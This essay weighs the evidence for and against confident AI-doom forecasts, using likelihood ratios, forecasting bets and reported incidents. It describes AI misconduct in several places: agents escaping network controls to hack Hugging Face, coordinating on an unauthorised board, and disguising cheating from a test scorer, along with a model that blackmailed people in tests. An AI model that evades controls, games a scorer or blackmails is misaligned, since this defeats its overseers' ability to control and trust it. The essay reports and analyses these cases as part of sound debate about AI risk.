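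Barnett and his colleagues want the theory to imply something about AI systems that already exist. They agree that asking to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, but they call a theory with implications only for superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They complain that the book's chapter on AI goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no research on real systems. They also say that Yudkowsky was writing about AI long before language models existed, and foresaw neither the models nor how easily developers would get them to behave helpfully. When the models arrived, they say, he maintained that his theory had been compatible with them all along.

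Barnett had raised much the same objection in 2024, in a comment on MIRI's description of its communications strategy. He wrote that anyone whose model of the world supports sweeping and confident claims about doom should also be able to use it to make new predictions about the years before doom. He put the risk of extinction from AI this century below 20%. Because he also co-wrote the essay, the two criticisms aren't independent.

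The objection is to near-certainty. Barnett agrees that a superintelligence could be dangerous, and that claim doesn't require a record of successful predictions.

### Knowing the end but not the middle

Yudkowsky has answered that end points are easier to predict than the points in between, which is sometimes true. For example, we can predict that an ice cube in a warm room will melt without knowing which corner will melt first or what shape the cube will have after two minutes. Similarly, we can't predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in 10¹⁸.

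But in both examples, the theory also makes predictions we can check before the end. Suppose you put a 20-gram ice cube in 200 grams of water at 80°C. When half the cube has melted and mixed in, the water should have cooled to about 72°C, if no heat has escaped. If your thermometer still reads 80°C, you have misunderstood something. The theory of radioactive decay can't predict when a single atom will decay, but it does predict that about half the remaining atoms in a large sample will decay each minute, which you could confirm with a Geiger counter in five minutes.

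More importantly, people had confirmed both theories on other ice and other atoms long before they made the forecast. We have watched ice melt completely many times, so we don't need to observe this particular cube.

The evidence for a forecast that AI will defeat humanity covers only some of the necessary steps. Training has to leave an AI with goals its developers didn't intend, the AI has to keep those goals when people try to correct it, and it has to be able to defeat humanity. Researchers have many examples of the first step, such as models that became malicious after training on insecure code. They have a few examples of AI systems resisting correction in staged tests. No AI has defeated humanity, and no one has tested a superintelligence's goals.

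People have sometimes predicted an end state correctly without this kind of evidence. Leonardo da Vinci studied birds and concluded that people could fly, about four centuries before anyone built a working aeroplane. His designs were wrong, but he was claiming only that flight was possible, and every bird he saw was evidence for that. The same kind of reasoning supports the claim that people could build something more intelligent than themselves, but it gives much less support to being 99% sure of what would happen next.

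A better reply from Yudkowsky's defenders is that the problem affects both sides. If the pessimistic theory and its rival imply the same observations until a superintelligence exists, nothing we see before then can favour either, so the lack of evidence for the pessimistic theory would be no reason to believe the rival. Each of us would keep the credence we started with, and anyone claiming 99% would have to justify starting there.

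### How far an observation should move us

In practice, the two theories don't imply exactly the same things, and the likelihood ratio tells us how much any difference is worth. Suppose you give the pessimistic theory a credence of 20%. You then observe something that had a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.6 if its rival is true. The likelihood ratio is

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

A credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 4, and 1.5/5.5 is about 27%.

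A pessimist could truthfully say they had been 90% sure this would happen, but your credence rises by only seven points because optimists expected it too.

| Probability if the pessimistic theory is true | Probability if its rival is true | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |

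An observation is strong evidence for a theory only if the theory's opponents thought it unlikely. If the rival theory gives an observation a probability of 0.6, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however confidently the pessimist predicted it. Raising the probability of a theory from 20% to 99% takes a combined ratio of 396, so you would need 15 independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 each.

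Your credence must also fall if the observation in the example doesn't happen. The probabilities of that are 0.1 and 0.4, so your credence drops from 20% to about 6%. If anyone at MIRI says recent events have made them more confident, they must accept that different events would have made them less confident. Their theory would then be testable after all, and we could ask them which events would have lowered their confidence.

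Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify the premises behind opinions that guests gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and compared over 9,000 pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion. People on opposite sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts.

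The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun thinks people will develop countermeasures, as they have for other technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. Two podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, but their disagreement suggests why news about today's systems changes so few minds. To learn which of them is right, we would need to see how people cope with failures as AI gets more powerful.

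### Six worrying cases

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems, listing six cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement. In one, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed people in tests. In others, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect such cases if AIs have "alien drives" that usually, but not always, lead them to be helpful.

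*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that all of these behaviours are human. Hitler was a person, and people blackmail, cheat and flatter one another. Barnett and his colleagues conclude that the behaviours are better evidence for human drives than for alien ones.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points to behaviour that is harder to call human, such as a version of ChatGPT that kept bringing up spirals and got users to post about them online. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring, given what the Nazis did. A commenter on the forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly says that even a single human who became superintelligent could cause a disaster. That seems right. Evidence that an AI's drives are human weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's account of training much more than it lowers the risk.

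Barnett and his colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would "most naturally predict" such plots. S.K. answers that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a plot would gain it nothing. If so, the lack of plots is about equally likely under both theories and is hardly evidence for either. It wouldn't refute the pessimistic theory, but the theory's claim about plots would also remain untested.

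Another reason Yudkowsky and Soares give for discounting good behaviour is that companies train their chatbots to seem friendly. A chatbot's claim to be friendly is therefore weak evidence of what it wants. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence because it appears despite the training.

It is fair to give an AI's good behaviour in a test less weight than misbehaviour, but good behaviour is still evidence against the pessimistic theory. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of misbehaving in a certain test if the theory is true and a 25% chance if it isn't. If the AI misbehaves, the odds on the theory double. The chance of good behaviour is 50% if the theory is true and 75% if it isn't, so if the AI behaves well, the odds fall by a third.

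Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to a superintelligence, perhaps because AIs will have rewritten themselves by then. They may be right about this too, but that would weaken their six cases as much as it would weaken the evidence of good behaviour.

### The agents that broke out

The events of 2026 are a better test, because both sides had published their views beforehand. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the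 goals of their tasks.

In a joint investigation, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 *agents* had been exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Agents are AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Most often, they were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They worked hard to disguise their cheating from the scorer, but they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

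The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from restricted environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Pessimists had expected something like this. Duncan Sabien, who defends MIRI's position, says MIRI has been predicting deception, hacking and unplanned drives for years, but these predictions were broad. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* said people had predicted the behaviour long ago "in the macro", but that they personally hadn't foreseen details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own chances for the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and described the attack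 as a major warning shot.

The optimists at Mechanize had partly expected it too. In 2025, they named *reward hacking* (getting a high score by cheating) as one of the most plausible future risks. They also predicted a period when AIs would be strong enough to resist control in some situations but not others, and said that people would notice and correct problems during that period.

Correcting the behaviour has gone less well than the optimists suggested. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced it back to May, more than two months before the attack, so the company had time to stop it and didn't. OpenAI did shut down the main model involved, but pessimists also thought developers could still do that with systems at today's level, so the shutdown doesn't favour either side.

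Neither side gave a probability for such an attack, so we have to guess. Suppose that in late 2025, pessimists would have given a 50% chance that a leading company's agents would break into another company within a year without being told to, and the optimists at Mechanize would have given 25%. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a 20% credence in the pessimists' view to 33%.

The agents' motives should lower the credence a little. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Attempts to secure their own survival or hide from people would have been more alarming. If the investigators' findings about motives were 0.8 times as likely under the pessimistic theory as under its rival, the combined ratio is 1.6 and the final credence is 29%.

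The test also made cheating more likely. It asked the agents to hack, and according to someone who read METR's full report, about 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. An agent that can't succeed honestly has a strong incentive to cheat, whether or not it would grow into something that kills everyone.

We also shouldn't count 700 agents as 700 observations, because they were mostly copies of one model, faced the same test, and talked to one another. The dozens of incidents at other companies are better evidence, although those companies use similar training methods.

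The attack is much stronger evidence against the more optimistic view that ordinary training had already made agents reliable enough to stay within their instructions. If people who held that view gave an attack like this a 2% chance, the ratio against them is 25. OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind incidents like this one and how training produced them. But OpenAI limited this investigation to seven days of activity and an agreed set of questions. Readers complained that METR and Redwood weren't allowed to examine how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Knowing that would have helped us choose between the two theories much more than another count of how many agents took part.

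### AI systems that fix AI systems

In August 2026, a month after the attack, Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers, AI systems that do research themselves, mitigated ten alignment failures. People had argued for years about whether this could work, and the result appears to favour the optimists.

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. The team planned to build AI researchers of roughly human ability and have them do much of the work. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi welcomed the money and effort but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan because he couldn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

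The blog post *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* compares the plan to digging. If alignment is like shovelling sand, enough AI workers will get it done, but if there is bedrock underneath, no amount of human-level labour will help. The post also says we are far from knowing how to tell whether anyone has solved alignment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, was more hopeful in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He agreed that current methods won't work on superhuman systems, but he thought researchers could muddle through, partly because many easy improvements remained.

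Aschenbrenner would have expected automated researchers to reduce some alignment failures. The pessimists could have expected it too, since they never denied that some alignment problems are easier to solve than others. Before anyone can ask an AI to fix a failure, they must have noticed it and have a way to measure improvement. Pessimists worry most about failures that nobody notices, in systems too powerful to correct afterwards.

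Suppose the result had a probability of 0.9 on the optimistic view and 0.7 on the pessimistic one. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.78, which lowers a credence of 20% in the pessimistic theory to 16%. Including the ratio of 1.6 for the Hugging Face attack brings the credence to about 24%. Both events were important news for people who work on AI safety, but with these guesses, together they raise the credence by only about four percentage points.

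In a harder and more informative version of the study, one team could train hidden bad goals into several models, and another team's automated researchers would have to find and remove those goals without knowing what they were. Someone who believes in bedrock should expect this to fail more often as the models get smarter, while Aschenbrenner should expect it to keep working for some time. If both sides wrote down their probabilities first, we could learn more from one result than from a long argument about what each side had meant.

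### A bet on a mathematics contest

In late 2021, Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led a safety team at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly and to change the economy a great deal before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought progress could be much more sudden. They looked for something to bet on that would be settled soon.

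Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly difficult to agree on a bet. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, quotes a frustrated commenter who says that Christiano's attempts to get Yudkowsky to bet went "nowhere, or barely anywhere". The commenter credits Christiano for being so willing to bet, but thinks the one question the two men settled on was weak and had little to do with the risk from AI.

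Christiano and Yudkowsky each forecast whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% or less, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard months before the deadline.

The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If you had trusted the two men's views of AI progress equally, you should now give Yudkowsky's about 67%. If no AI had reached the standard, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92 at his lowest figure, and your trust in his view would have fallen only to 48%. The bet could therefore raise your trust in his view much more than it could lower it. But he hadn't forecast the medal either, and had only given it a higher probability than Christiano had.

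The superforecasters, at 2.3%, did worse than both. The ratio in Yudkowsky's favour against them is about 7, even though they forecast later and with more information. This is a good reason to take him seriously when he says AI might suddenly get better at something.

The bet's result is much weaker evidence about extinction, because Christiano also thinks that AI could take over. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance of extinction if Yudkowsky is right about the pace of progress and a 20% chance if Christiano is. Increasing your confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 67% raises the overall chance of extinction from 40% to about 47%. That increase comes entirely from having less time to prepare.

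The medal is not evidence of what AIs want, so an enthusiast who thinks superintelligence will be perfectly safe could have predicted a gold medal by 2025 more confidently than Yudkowsky did, and would have won more from the same bet.
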